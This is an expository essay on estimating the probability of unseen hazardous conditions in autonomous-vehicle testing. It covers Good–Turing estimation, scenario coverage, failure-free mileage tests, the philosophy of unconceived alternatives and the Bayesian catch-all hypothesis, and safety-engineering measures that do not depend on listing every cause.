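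The example is some way from the worst case, which needs slightly more conditions than records, all equally common. Around 43% of the records would then involve a condition seen only once, compared with 5% here. Rajaraman and colleagues also give a formula for the expected squared error under any particular distribution:

(1/n) × [2Φ₂/n + (Φ₁/n)(1 − Φ₁/n)],

averaged over possible samples. Putting in the observed counts gives an error of about 1.3 points. An estimate of 5%, give or take a point or two, is good enough for deciding whether to keep collecting data.

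Better formulas help only a little. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) used an algorithm to search for an estimator suited to each sample. The resulting squared errors were roughly 80% of Good–Turing's, which would reduce an error of 1.3 points to about 1.2. Vipulanandan and colleagues address small samples, where a few chance singletons (types seen once) can change the estimate a lot. In the sample of 15 answers, one more singleton adds nearly 7 points. Their method therefore pulls the estimate towards 50%, and does so more strongly when singletons account for more of the observed probability. It estimated the missing mass about as well as Good–Turing on artificial data and somewhat better on samples of words from real texts. With their settings, the correction would raise the car company's 5% to at most 5.4%.

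These errors are in percentage points, which can make a poor estimate look accurate when the missing mass is tiny. If the true figure is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.0001 points, but a safety engineer would want to know whether the figure is one in a million or one in a thousand. The *relative* error, meaning the error as a fraction of the true value, matters more in such cases. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution, even with an arbitrarily large sample.

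The proof uses conditions that come in pairs. Each pair is half as common as the pair before it, and within a pair one condition is three times as common as the other, but nobody knows which. Suppose the records contain all the common pairs, one condition from the next pair, and nothing rarer. The unseen partner has either three quarters or one quarter of that pair's probability. All the rarer pairs together have as much probability as this one pair, so the missing mass is either 1.75 or 1.25 times the pair's probability. The records can be identical in both cases, so any formula gives the same estimate for both and is wrong by about a sixth or more in at least one. With more data, the same problem occurs at a rarer pair.

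The theorem's proof shows that such an error has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. This is enough to rule out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that estimates are usually bad. Mossel and Ohannessian say they didn't try to find the best constants.

An assumption about the rarest conditions avoids the difficulty. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) assumes a *regularly varying* tail, in which the j-th most common condition has a probability roughly proportional to 1/j^(1/α), with α between 0 and 1. The relative error of Good–Turing then shrinks towards zero at a rate of about n^(−α/2), where n is the number of observations. For exact power laws, no estimator can achieve a faster rate. If the probabilities fall as 1/j², α is one half, and halving the relative error takes 16 times as much data.

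A heavy tail is bad for safety but helps estimation, because it keeps supplying new singletons to count. A team can check that the conditions it has seen follow a power law, but it has to assume that those too rare to have appeared in its records do as well.

All these results also treat the records as independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017) admit in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* that this can be unrealistic even for words, since each word in a sentence depends on the ones before. In driving, if a snowstorm causes six interventions in one afternoon, snow never counts as a singleton, although the team has met only one storm. Conditions that arrive in such bursts make the estimate too low, and counting each storm once would help.

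### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Some developers hope to make a car safe by driving it a long way and fixing whatever goes wrong. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary worlds to show when this fails. In both, the car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the company tests it for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
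|---|---|---|
| **Number of kinds** | 100 | 100,000 |
| **Each kind occurs once every** | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| **Share of kinds seen in testing** | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| **Miles per surprise after fixing those seen** | Far more than a million, with luck | 1.01 million |

In the second world, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful repairs improve safety by 1%. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, which draws on a paper by Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), makes the general point that removing even a large number of defects from an essentially infinite pool barely improves the system.

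Both worlds produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, so counting surprises can't distinguish them, but the Good–Turing estimate can. In the first world, almost none of the surprises would be singletons, meaning the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be near zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 would be singletons, so the estimate would be 99%. A company can therefore use its own records to find out whether it is in something like the second world long before it has driven a billion miles.

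Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide describing the real world, and the numbers are illustrative. The argument also assumes that every repair fixes only one kind of surprise. A repair that slows the car whenever its view ahead is too short might deal with hundreds of kinds at once. But a repair can also introduce a new fault, so the assumption isn't always too pessimistic.

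### Are all the driving scenarios in the database?

Several research groups have applied such methods to *scenario types*, like "cut-in" or "lane change", to decide when a company has recorded enough traffic. In a thesis for StreetWise, a project that collects traffic scenarios, Celin used expert knowledge and estimators from biology to estimate how many classes of scenario an automated vehicle might have to handle.

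Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, start from the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many packets someone must buy to get every picture in a set. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate how often each type occurs.
2. Add one imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a chosen probability such as 1 in 10,000, and scale the others down to make room.
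3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that is enough in, say, 99% of the simulations. If the company has more records than that and hasn't seen a new type, it can stop collecting.

In one made-up example with 45 types of motorway scenario, a company would need 46,561 records, so one with 50,000 could stop collecting. For an imaginary type ten times rarer, it would need 512,982.

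When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, a formula gives nearly the same answer without a simulation. The chance of missing a type with probability p in n records is about e^(−np), and setting this to 1% gives n = 4.6/p, or about 46,000 for p = 1 in 10,000. (For the rarer type it gives about 460,000, somewhat below the simulated figure.)

Hauer and colleagues conclude that, with a probability of 99%, no new type this common exists. This conclusion is stronger than the calculation supports, because the 99% is the chance of having seen such a type if one exists. Calculating the probability that none exists also requires a judgement about how likely one was to begin with. In addition, the calculation covers only one hypothetical type. If there are 100 types with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the chance that at least one is still missing after 46,000 records is about 63%.

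A company can get a better guarantee from the same amount of data by fixing its list of types first and then collecting 46,000 fresh records. If none of them falls outside the list, the company can say with 99% confidence that all unlisted types *together* make up less than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The guarantee still covers only the kind of driving the company recorded. Hauer and colleagues note that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios from the mountains.

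Other measures describe how well a database covers a given set of categories. One question in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) is whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the ODD. Earlier work by de Gelder used tags to describe scenarios and estimate how well they covered an ODD. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) object in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* that this approach can't detect unknown scenarios that the tags don't describe.

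If the categories are fixed in advance, software can count exactly how many remain unseen, so no estimate is needed. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) did this for 113,767 segments of simulated driving. One reduced set of categories was 97% covered, with a single class missing. In the full classification, 3,702 classes had not appeared, too many to examine in detail. Like pairwise coverage, such a count can't reveal a condition that isn't on the list.

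### Deciding what counts as one condition

Engineers have to decide when two interventions have the same cause before they can count singletons. The Good–Turing estimate is 100% if they describe the causes in so much detail that all 500 interventions are unique, and zero if they file every intervention under "something unexpected", because there are then no singletons.

Engineers can reasonably disagree within this range too. Suppose the 25 singletons include smoke, dust, steam and exhaust gas. An engineer who combines them into "particles in the air" has a single condition that occurred four times, and the estimate drops from 5% to 4.2%. Interventions that nobody can explain are a bigger problem. In the study of laser sensors described earlier, experts could suggest a new condition for only 33 of 62 surprising scenes. Suppose the car company had another 20 unexplained interventions among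 its 500. Counting each as a separate condition would give 45 singletons and an estimate of 9%, while treating them all as one condition would leave the estimate at 5%.

Automatic sorting still requires people to choose how many categories to use, as they did when Roßberg and colleagues trained a neural network to sort motorway scenarios. With more categories, the scenarios in each are more alike but each category is rarer, so a company needs more data before it can call the set complete. A poster by Rossberg (2026) presents a framework for measuring this trade-off. Roßberg and colleagues' network assigns each scenario to the nearest category, however poorly it fits, and uses only the positions and speeds of vehicles. Smoke could therefore affect the result only by changing how people drive. Hauer and colleagues noticed a similar problem in one of their examples, which was based on real data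 from American roads. The original analysts had defined six types by hand and assigned all the data to them, so they could not discover a seventh.

A sensible rule is to treat two interventions as the same condition if one repair would deal with both. The team should write down this rule before counting, because otherwise it can lower the estimate by merging a few categories. It can also report the estimate at two or three levels of detail to show how much the result depends on how finely the conditions are divided.

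### Rare is not the same as harmless

The missing mass is a probability, so a small value does not rule out a serious danger. In the example, the unseen 5% might consist entirely of plastic bags and odd shadows that make the car brake gently, or it might include a tunnel fire.

Engineers can partly account for harm by recording the damage from each intervention, adding up the damage for the singletons alone, and dividing by n. By the same leave-one-out reasoning, this estimates the average damage per intervention from conditions not yet seen. If 2 of the 25 singletons caused a minor collision, about 0.4% of future interventions should involve both a new condition and a minor collision. But the sum includes only the kinds of damage that have already happened. A condition that occurs once in a million interventions and kills 20 people will almost certainly be absent from a sample of 500, yet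 it contributes as much expected harm as one that kills one person every 50,000 interventions.

### Driving a long way without a failure

A company can avoid the question of types altogether by counting harmful events, whatever their cause. If such events occur independently at a constant rate of R per mile, the chance of none in d miles is e^(−Rd). Suppose the highest acceptable rate is A. The company wants a test that a system with a higher rate would pass at most 5% of the time, so it needs e^(−Ad) = 0.05. For a general confidence level C, the distance is

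d = −ln(1 − C) / A.

According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 uses this formula in an annex, with automatic emergency braking as the example. At 95% confidence, the distance is about 3/A.

How to choose A is a separate question, but human driving gives an idea of the scale. Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, put the rate of fatal events for human drivers at about one in 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher would therefore take 300 million miles without a fatal event, or 460 million for 99% confidence.

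As in the earlier example of a clean test, the limit includes the effect of unlisted conditions on the test roads. But the test won't reveal what the dangerous conditions are, and a good system can easily fail it:

| True rate of harmful events | Chance of passing at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| **Equal to the limit** | 5% |
| **Half the limit** | 22% |
| **A tenth of the limit** | 74% |
| **A hundredth of the limit** | 97% |

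After a failure, the company can't simply drive further, because repeated extensions would let bad systems pass too often. Depending on how serious the event was, it has to modify the car and start a new test. It could have planned for one failure from the start, but the required distance would then have been 4.7/A. Koopman, Kane and Black add that a repair can cause new faults, so a company that relies on field testing alone has to reset the mileage to zero after every fix. Such a company would never finish testing if it updated its software every few weeks.

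Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to shorten such tests and found that none could fully replace driving on real roads. One approach splits the dangerous behaviour into steps. For example, an emergency braking system brakes needlessly only after it has wrongly predicted a collision. Wrong predictions may be much more common than needless braking, so a team can measure their rate in fewer miles. It then multiplies this rate by the share of wrong predictions that lead to braking to estimate how often the system brakes needlessly. The estimate includes unlisted causes as long as every needless braking event follows a wrong prediction. If the team instead splits the risk by outside causes, such as spray and low sun, the estimate omits any cause the team forgot to list.

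The formula also requires failures to be independent, and in a fleet they often aren't. Koopman, Kane and Black give the examples of wildfires, unusual Halloween costumes and the change to daylight saving time, which can affect many cars at once. A fleet of 10,000 cars could complete the 300 million miles in a few summer months without driving through a blizzard.

The more general problem is that conditions can become more or less common. Let q be the share of driving in which a condition occurs and r the failure rate under that condition. The overall failure rate is the sum of qr over all conditions, listed or not, and the test limits only this sum. If the company moves to a place where no condition is more than k times as common as before, and each r stays the same, the new rate can be at most k times the old one. To allow for any condition becoming ten times as common, the company would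 have to drive 3 billion failure-free miles instead of 300 million.

The two cities in the earlier example had a k of 100. If a condition never occurs on the test roads, there is no finite k, and no amount of further driving there can put an upper limit on the risk it poses elsewhere.

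## Unconceived alternatives and the catch-all hypothesis

Test mileage alone is not enough to support a company's claim that it has thought of every dangerous condition. Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar claim, that scientists have considered every serious explanation of their evidence.

### The best of a bad lot

People often reach a conclusion by elimination. They list the possible explanations, rule out all but one, and accept the one that remains. This works only if the true explanation was on the list.

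Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, gives the example of the phases of Venus, which Galileo observed through a telescope. In Ptolemy's system, where the sun and planets circle the Earth, Venus should always look much like a crescent. In Copernicus's system, where the Earth and planets circle the sun, it should range from a thin crescent to an almost full disc, and it does. Someone who knew only these two systems would conclude that the Earth moves. But Tycho Brahe had proposed a system in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary Earth, which produces the same phases. It also explained why astronomers saw no yearly shift in the positions of the stars, which Copernicans could explain only by placing the stars implausibly far away. Salmon considers Tycho's system the best theory available until Newton, although it was wrong about the Earth.

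The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this difficulty into an objection to *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of accepting whichever explanation best accounts for the evidence. People can choose only among explanations that somebody has proposed, so the winner may be the best of a bad lot. As Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) point out in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, the objection stands even if the best of all possible explanations is generally true. People who trust the best proposed explanation must also assume that the true one is probably among those proposed.

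Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, separates philosophers who reject the objection as misguided from those who accept that the rule of inference needs changing. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, changes the rule to require certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before people infer anything. This usually means waiting until an inquiry is well advanced. The advice is sensible, but much depends on how anyone can justify beliefs about explanations that nobody has worked out yet.

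### Bayes' theorem with a catch-all

One way to admit that a list of hypotheses may be incomplete is to add a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. Bayes' theorem then shows how evidence should change the probability of each hypothesis. Write H₁ to Hₙ for the hypotheses people have formulated, C for the catch-all and E for the evidence:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / [P(H₁) P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) P(E | Hₙ) + P(C) P(E | C)].

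P(Hᵢ) is the *prior*, the probability of hypothesis Hᵢ before the evidence E comes in, and P(Hᵢ | E) is the *posterior*, its probability afterwards. P(E | Hᵢ) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The catch-all hypothesis also needs a prior and a likelihood.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and checks each with a test strip for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five strips turn positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one.

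Suppose the inspector began with a probability of 1% for the catch-all and divided the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. The result depends on how probable she thinks five positives would be if neither hypothesis were true:

| Likelihood of five positives under the catch-all | Posterior for a careless kitchen | Posterior for the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Over 99.9999% | 0% |
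| **0.00032** | 98% | 2% |
| **0.01** | 61% | 39% |
| **0.1** | 14% | 86% |
| **1** | 1.6% | 98% |

The inspector has no good way to choose a row. The catch-all includes many possibilities, and the probability of five positives is 1 if someone contaminated the strips, 0 if the strips never turn positive, and about 0.03 if the kitchen infects half its dishes. The likelihood under the catch-all is a weighted average over all such possibilities, so she would need weights for the ones nobody has formulated. For scientific theories, Salmon calls the problem "utterly intractable", because solving it would require predicting the future history of science.

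The uncertainty would have mattered less if a careless kitchen had been certain to produce five positives, because its posterior would then have been at least 98% in every row. A catch-all with a small prior does the most damage when the evidence is improbable under every formulated hypothesis.

Statisticians had met this problem earlier. In a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), Barnard insists that a hypothesis is useful only if it is definite enough to give probabilities for the data. Dennis Lindley replies that a posterior only compares the hypotheses people have suggested, and that they will add a brilliant new one if somebody thinks of it tomorrow. Another participant objects that this would be inconsistent, because if the old probabilities already add up to 1, there is no probability left for the new hypothesis.

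### Reserving probability or doing without it

The philosopher Abner Shimony argued in 1970 that scientists should include a catch-all hypothesis, which covers the possibilities they have not yet thought of. As Salmon reports the argument, experience shows that serious scientists' proposals sometimes succeed, so each deserves more than a negligible prior. Experience also shows that science is hard, so the catch-all deserves a fairly high one. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all's prior a number, which is consistent with Salmon's account if Shimony meant "high" only loosely. Most people probably need reminding to leave room for unlisted possibilities, since participants in the fault-tree experiment put far too little under "all other problems". But without a number for the catch-all's prior, nobody can calculate how probable any theory is, and even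 a precise prior would leave the catch-all's likelihood unknown.

Salmon's solution is to compare only theories that somebody has formulated. Dividing Bayes' theorem for one theory by Bayes' theorem for another cancels the denominator, and the catch-all disappears with it:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

In every row of the table, a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one, but the inspector learns only which of these two explanations is better. If someone contaminated the strips, she has an enormous ratio in favour of a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

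Salmon's own history of optics illustrates the drawback. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster conceded that the wave theory of light had been more successful than any rival, but he still thought it false. It required an undetectable substance, the ether, to fill all of space. He also couldn't see how it would explain why a gas blocks light of one precise colour but lets through light of almost the same colour. The particle theory he preferred couldn't explain this either. A ratio between the two theories would not have shown that both were doing badly. Salmon grants that, with hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong by then. The missing colours turned out to depend on the structure of atoms, and they helped overthrow classical physics.

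John Earman discussed keeping the catch-all as a reserve of probability. When somebody formulates a new theory, scientists *shave off* part of the catch-all's probability and give it to the new theory, leaving the probabilities of the older theories unchanged. According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, Earman was not satisfied with this, because later theories get smaller and smaller shares. If the catch-all starts with 10% and each new theory is given half of what remains, the first gets 5% and the tenth about 0.01%, only because people thought of it later. Earman also doubted that shaving off could describe a scientific revolution, in which people come to see the whole range of possibilities differently.

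### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn try to keep Earman's reserve without saying how large it is. They offer two versions of *open-minded Bayesianism*. In the *vocal* version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood appear in the equations as symbols with no numerical value. In the *silent* version, the catch-all does not appear, and every probability is conditional on one of the formulated hypotheses being true. They recommend using the silent version most of the time and switching to the vocal version when a new hypothesis is proposed.

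The inspector would proceed like this:

1. She compares the two kinds of kitchen on the assumption that one of her two hypotheses is true, and finds the careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable.
2. She notices that five positives are very unlikely even for a careless kitchen, and this leads her to suspect the strips.
3. She takes the new hypothesis out of the catch-all and gives it a prior retroactively, as if she had thought of it before the meal.
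4. She scales down the priors of the two old hypotheses, keeping the ratio between them the same.
5. She applies Bayes' theorem to all three. With equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

Evidence she already had can therefore support a hypothesis she thought of later, which ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't allow. The answer is also fairly robust. If she gives the new hypothesis only half of the 1% she reserved in the earlier example, it is still about 32 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

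The inspector gives up any unconditional belief. She can say how probable each hypothesis is if the truth is among the three, but not how probable it is that the truth is among them. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this openly. Their answer to Earman's worry about shrinking shares also depends on leaving that probability unspecified, because a reserve of unspecified size never visibly runs out. Their rules don't determine when to look for a new hypothesis, so the inspector's suspicion in step 2 comes from her own good judgement.

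*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) identifies another drawback. Under standard conditions, ordinary Bayesians who include the true hypothesis among their options are guaranteed that their predictions will eventually agree with it. Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, because people could go on proposing false hypotheses tailored to the data so far. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for old evidence. The inspector would then have to test her suspicion afresh, for example by dipping a strip from the same packet in sterile water. Retesting is good practice anyway, but denying credit for old evidence gives up the feature that Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted most.

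### When a new possibility changes old beliefs

Step 4 of the inspector's procedure assumes that thinking of a new possibility should not change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Economists call this principle *Reverse Bayesianism*, after a proposal by Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. If P is a person's probabilities before and P⁺ afterwards, then for any two incompatible basic propositions A and B,

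P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality does not generally require the relative probabilities of existing hypotheses to stay the same when you become aware of a new possibility. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests a possibility you hadn't thought of, that they are planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes friendship more probable relative to an affair.

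They distinguish two ways for awareness to grow. Suppose you are going to a cinema without knowing what is on, and you have considered only thrillers and comedies. If you realise that the film might be a drama, your set of possibilities *expands*. If you realise that the dialogue, which will be in French or German, might be easy or difficult to follow, each old possibility splits in two. This is *refinement*, and it can also disturb old beliefs. Say you thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely. You now decide that the cinema's owner has an 80% chance of choosing a film with easy dialogue, and that 70% of such films are thrillers, compared with 30% of those with difficult dialogue. The probability of a thriller rises to

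0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

Defenders of the principle could say that you first became aware of the language level, which changed nothing, and then learned something about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson find this division artificial, because you learned nothing new about the owner. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by separating revising a person's set of possibilities from assigning probabilities to them, and argues that philosophers need a theory of the revision before they can state a rule for the probabilities. Even where Reverse Bayesianism is reasonable, it does not fully determine the new probabilities, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. For instance, it preserves the ratio between the probabilities of a thriller and a comedy, but does not settle how probable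 a drama is.

Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that the catch-all makes sense to the person using it, who would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, including those they cannot describe, to understand "everything else". Their model therefore builds a person's possibilities only from propositions the person is aware of. This avoids the catch-all, but the model provides no general rule for what should stay fixed when awareness grows. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends both the catch-all and orthodox Bayesianism, on the view that people who become aware of something new get better at telling apart possibilities that were there all along. It seems that a person could at least suspect that "something else" is true, as the inspector does before she thinks of the strips. But de Canson's defence supports using the catch-all without making its likelihood any easier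 to estimate.

### Stanford's argument from history

Nobody can inspect the theories that today's scientists have failed to think of, but historians can check how often earlier scientists missed one. Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding Our Grasp*, bases an argument on this record:

1. Scientists in the past repeatedly failed to conceive of serious alternatives to their theories.
2. The evidence they already had supported some of these alternatives about as well as it supported their own theories, and later scientists came to accept them.
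3. Today's scientists are probably in the same position, so they should not assume that they have eliminated every serious rival to their fundamental theories.

Stanford's main case studies are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin, for instance, supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and form the same parts in the offspring. He did not seriously consider that parent and child might resemble each other because the same inherited material had shaped both.

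The older *pessimistic induction* starts from the fact that many successful theories turned out to be false. Stanford's argument concerns theorists and the limits of what they think of. Anjan Chakravartty called this new emphasis a red herring, since a good answer to the older argument would answer Stanford's too. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends the emphasis because it explains why science falls short when it does. A popular answer to the older argument is that the parts of old theories responsible for their success were true and survived. Stanford replies that people can identify the surviving parts only in hindsight. In Brewster's day, most supporters of the wave theory would have named the ether as an essential part.

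Critics also object that science has changed. There are far more scientists than in Darwin's time, with better instruments and stronger incentives to overturn one another's work, so a serious rival is less likely to go unnoticed. Dellsén's *Realism and the absence of rivals* puts the argument in terms of probability. Whether the absence of known rivals is evidence that none exist depends on how likely scientists would have been to find one, which depends in turn on factors such as how scientific communities are organised. In later work, Stanford replies that the changes in science may have made rivals more likely to go unnoticed, because professional careers, peer review and large projects reward scientists for extending accepted theories and make unorthodox ones risky. Both effects are plausible, and the number of scientists alone doesn't determine which is stronger, since a large group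 with the same training may search less widely than a small group with varied training.

Another objection is that Stanford's argument is strongest for fundamental theories about things nobody can observe directly, and much weaker for, say, the cause of a power cut. The disputed cases lie in between. In *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis* (2009), Stanford agrees with Sherri Roush that scientists' inability to consider every serious alternative is the main challenge to trusting their theories, but he and Roush disagree about where it applies. Roush thinks experimenters overcame the problem for the existence of atoms by testing a claim modest enough that it and its negation covered every possibility. Stanford doubts that this strategy generally works for fundamental theories.

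Stanford's cases show that capable scientists can miss good alternatives for decades. They are less useful for estimating how often this happens, because historians tend to study theories that were later replaced. A fair estimate would also have to include theories that still have no serious rival after a long search.

### When a failed search is evidence

Particle physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles can have mass, long before they could test it. One reason was that nobody had found another way to account for the data. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask when such a failure supports a theory. They prove that it makes the theory more likely to agree with all past and future observations under these conditions:

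- People are not already certain that the theory has infinitely many alternatives.
- Having more alternatives never makes scientists less likely to find one, and sometimes makes them more likely to.
- A theory with fewer alternatives is at least as likely to be right, and sometimes more likely.
- The number of alternatives is independent of how hard the search is, which includes how able the scientists are.
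- The failed search bears on the theory only through what it indicates about the number of alternatives.

The conditions are weak, so a failed search for alternatives will often be some evidence for the theory, but how strong that evidence is depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose a theory has either one alternative or nine, with equal probability, and that exactly one of the candidates is right, with each equally likely to be. The theory's initial probability is then 30%. On an easy problem, scientists fail to find any alternative 60% of the time if there is one, and 10% of the time if there are nine. On a hard problem, they fail 95% and 90% of the time.

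| Difficulty of the problem | Probability of the theory before the search | After a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 30% | 44% |
| **Hard** | 30% | 31% |
| **Unknown, with even odds** | 30% | 34% |

In the last row, the failure also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 73%. The failure supports the explanation that we are not good enough at this much more than it supports the theory. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this rival explanation and say it weakens the argument.

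How hard people looked also matters. Scientists had steady electric currents from 1800, when Alessandro Volta invented the battery, but Hans Christian Ørsted did not discover that a current moves a compass needle until 1820. According to Salmon, hardly anyone had apparently tried the experiment before then, partly because static charges have no such effect. The needle also turns at right angles to the wire, so someone who started with it in that position could easily have seen nothing. The almost two decades without a discovery were therefore poor evidence that no effect existed.

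Dawid and colleagues suggest judging how many alternatives a theory is likely to have by looking at similar theories from the same research programme. If these repeatedly made correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, and the same may hold for the new theory. Tushar Menon objects that the no-alternatives argument gives significant support only with implausibly contrived priors. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid replies that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful field. If he is right, the argument helps least in a new field with no record of success, where people have the least other evidence.

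Their mathematics also implies that a small doubt can greatly raise the expected number of alternatives. Someone can be 99% sure that a theory has at most three alternatives, and the expected number will still be infinite if the remaining 1% is spread over all larger numbers *k* in proportion to 1/*k*².

### A claim to have listed every condition

A team that says it has listed every relevant condition is claiming that the catch-all hypothesis is false. If the team's reason is that it has found nothing new for months, it is making a no-alternatives argument. The strength of that argument depends on whether the team would have found a missing condition if there had been one. The planted-hazard test suggested earlier would give some idea of how well the team finds missing conditions, though only for kinds of hazard that somebody already knows about.

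If a car brakes in a way that is very unlikely under every listed cause, the team is in the inspector's position and should resist assigning the event to the least unlikely item on the list. Adding a condition, such as smoke, refines the team's description of the road. It may also change the team's older estimates, because smoke could have caused some of the failures blamed on low sun.

Several hazards can be real at once, but at most one of several incompatible theories can be true. An alternative theory that nobody has conceived may therefore turn out to be right and the accepted theory wrong, whereas discovering that black ice is dangerous does not make smoke harmless. A team that has listed 90 of the 100 conditions that are dangerous for a car can work on all 90 without knowing about the other ten. It needs an exhaustive list only if it wants to infer that the car is safe because it handles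 everything on the list. To support the more modest claim that the remaining risk is small, it can use evidence that scientists comparing fundamental theories usually lack, such as how often its cars fail for any reason, listed or not.

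## Design measures that do not need a list of causes

A company can also limit the harm from a failure without knowing what will cause it. A seat belt restrains a passenger whether smoke, ice or a software fault caused the crash.

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sorted 24 principles of safety engineering into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They argue that a distinction from decision theory makes these easier to understand. People face *risk* when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and *uncertainty* when they don't, or when they don't even know what the outcomes are. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* explains that engineers take many safety measures to protect against uncertainty, by limiting the damage from unknown sources of failure.

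### Four ways to limit an effect

*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of controlling it. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) gives the example of an airship that contains no hydrogen. The designers of a hydrogen airship have to prevent every spark, so they need to think of everything that could cause one. If they use helium, the gas won't burn even if they overlook a source of sparks.

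*Safety reserves* make a system stronger than it should need to be. With a safety factor of 2, a bridge can bear twice the greatest load that engineers expect, so it could lose nearly half its strength to an unknown flaw and still stand. According to Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006), such factors are meant to compensate for heavier loads, weaker materials, imperfect theory, human error and "possibly unknown failure mechanisms". But a reserve can be smaller than engineers think if the estimate behind it is wrong. Ariane's engineers left some variables unprotected partly because they believed the margins were large, which was true for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5.

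A *safe fail* design puts the system in a harmless state when something stops working. For example, a train driver has to keep holding a dead man's handle, and the train stops if the driver falls asleep or has a heart attack and lets go. The train may not stop if the driver slumps over the handle.

*Procedural safeguards* include audits, training and warnings. Hansson also recommends authorising workers to halt a process they consider acutely dangerous. Workers can do this for reasons the designers never imagined, but the safeguard fails if they aren't paying attention, as when Uber's operator in Tempe was looking at her phone.

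Werling and colleagues describe a simple measure of this kind for cars that help a driver stay in lane. A sudden, strong steering movement could take the car out of its lane before the driver could react, so engineers cap the steering force. The cap needs no information about the road and works regardless of which software error caused the movement. The car can still drift gently out of its lane, and the driver has to correct that, so the cap is much less useful in a car whose driver may look away.

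### Halving the speed

A moving car has an energy of ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. To stop it, the brakes have to remove all of this energy. If the friction coefficient between tyres and road is μ and gravity is g, the braking force on a flat road is at most μmg, so the braking distance d satisfies

½mv² = μmgd, which gives d = v² / (2μg).

Halving the speed therefore quarters the car's energy and braking distance, whatever the obstacle is. It only halves the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. The figures below are the British Highway Code's typical distances, as given in the AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026), plus the energy of a 1,500 kg car.

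| | 40 mph | 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance before braking starts** | 12 m | 6 m |
| **Braking distance** | 24 m | 6 m |
| **Total stopping distance** | 36 m | 12 m |
| **Energy** | 240 kJ | 60 kJ |

A lower speed helps a car stop in time whether or not anyone listed the obstacle in advance. If something appears 12 metres ahead, a car travelling at 20 mph just manages to stop, while one travelling at 40 mph covers the 12 metres before the brakes come on and hits the obstacle at full speed.

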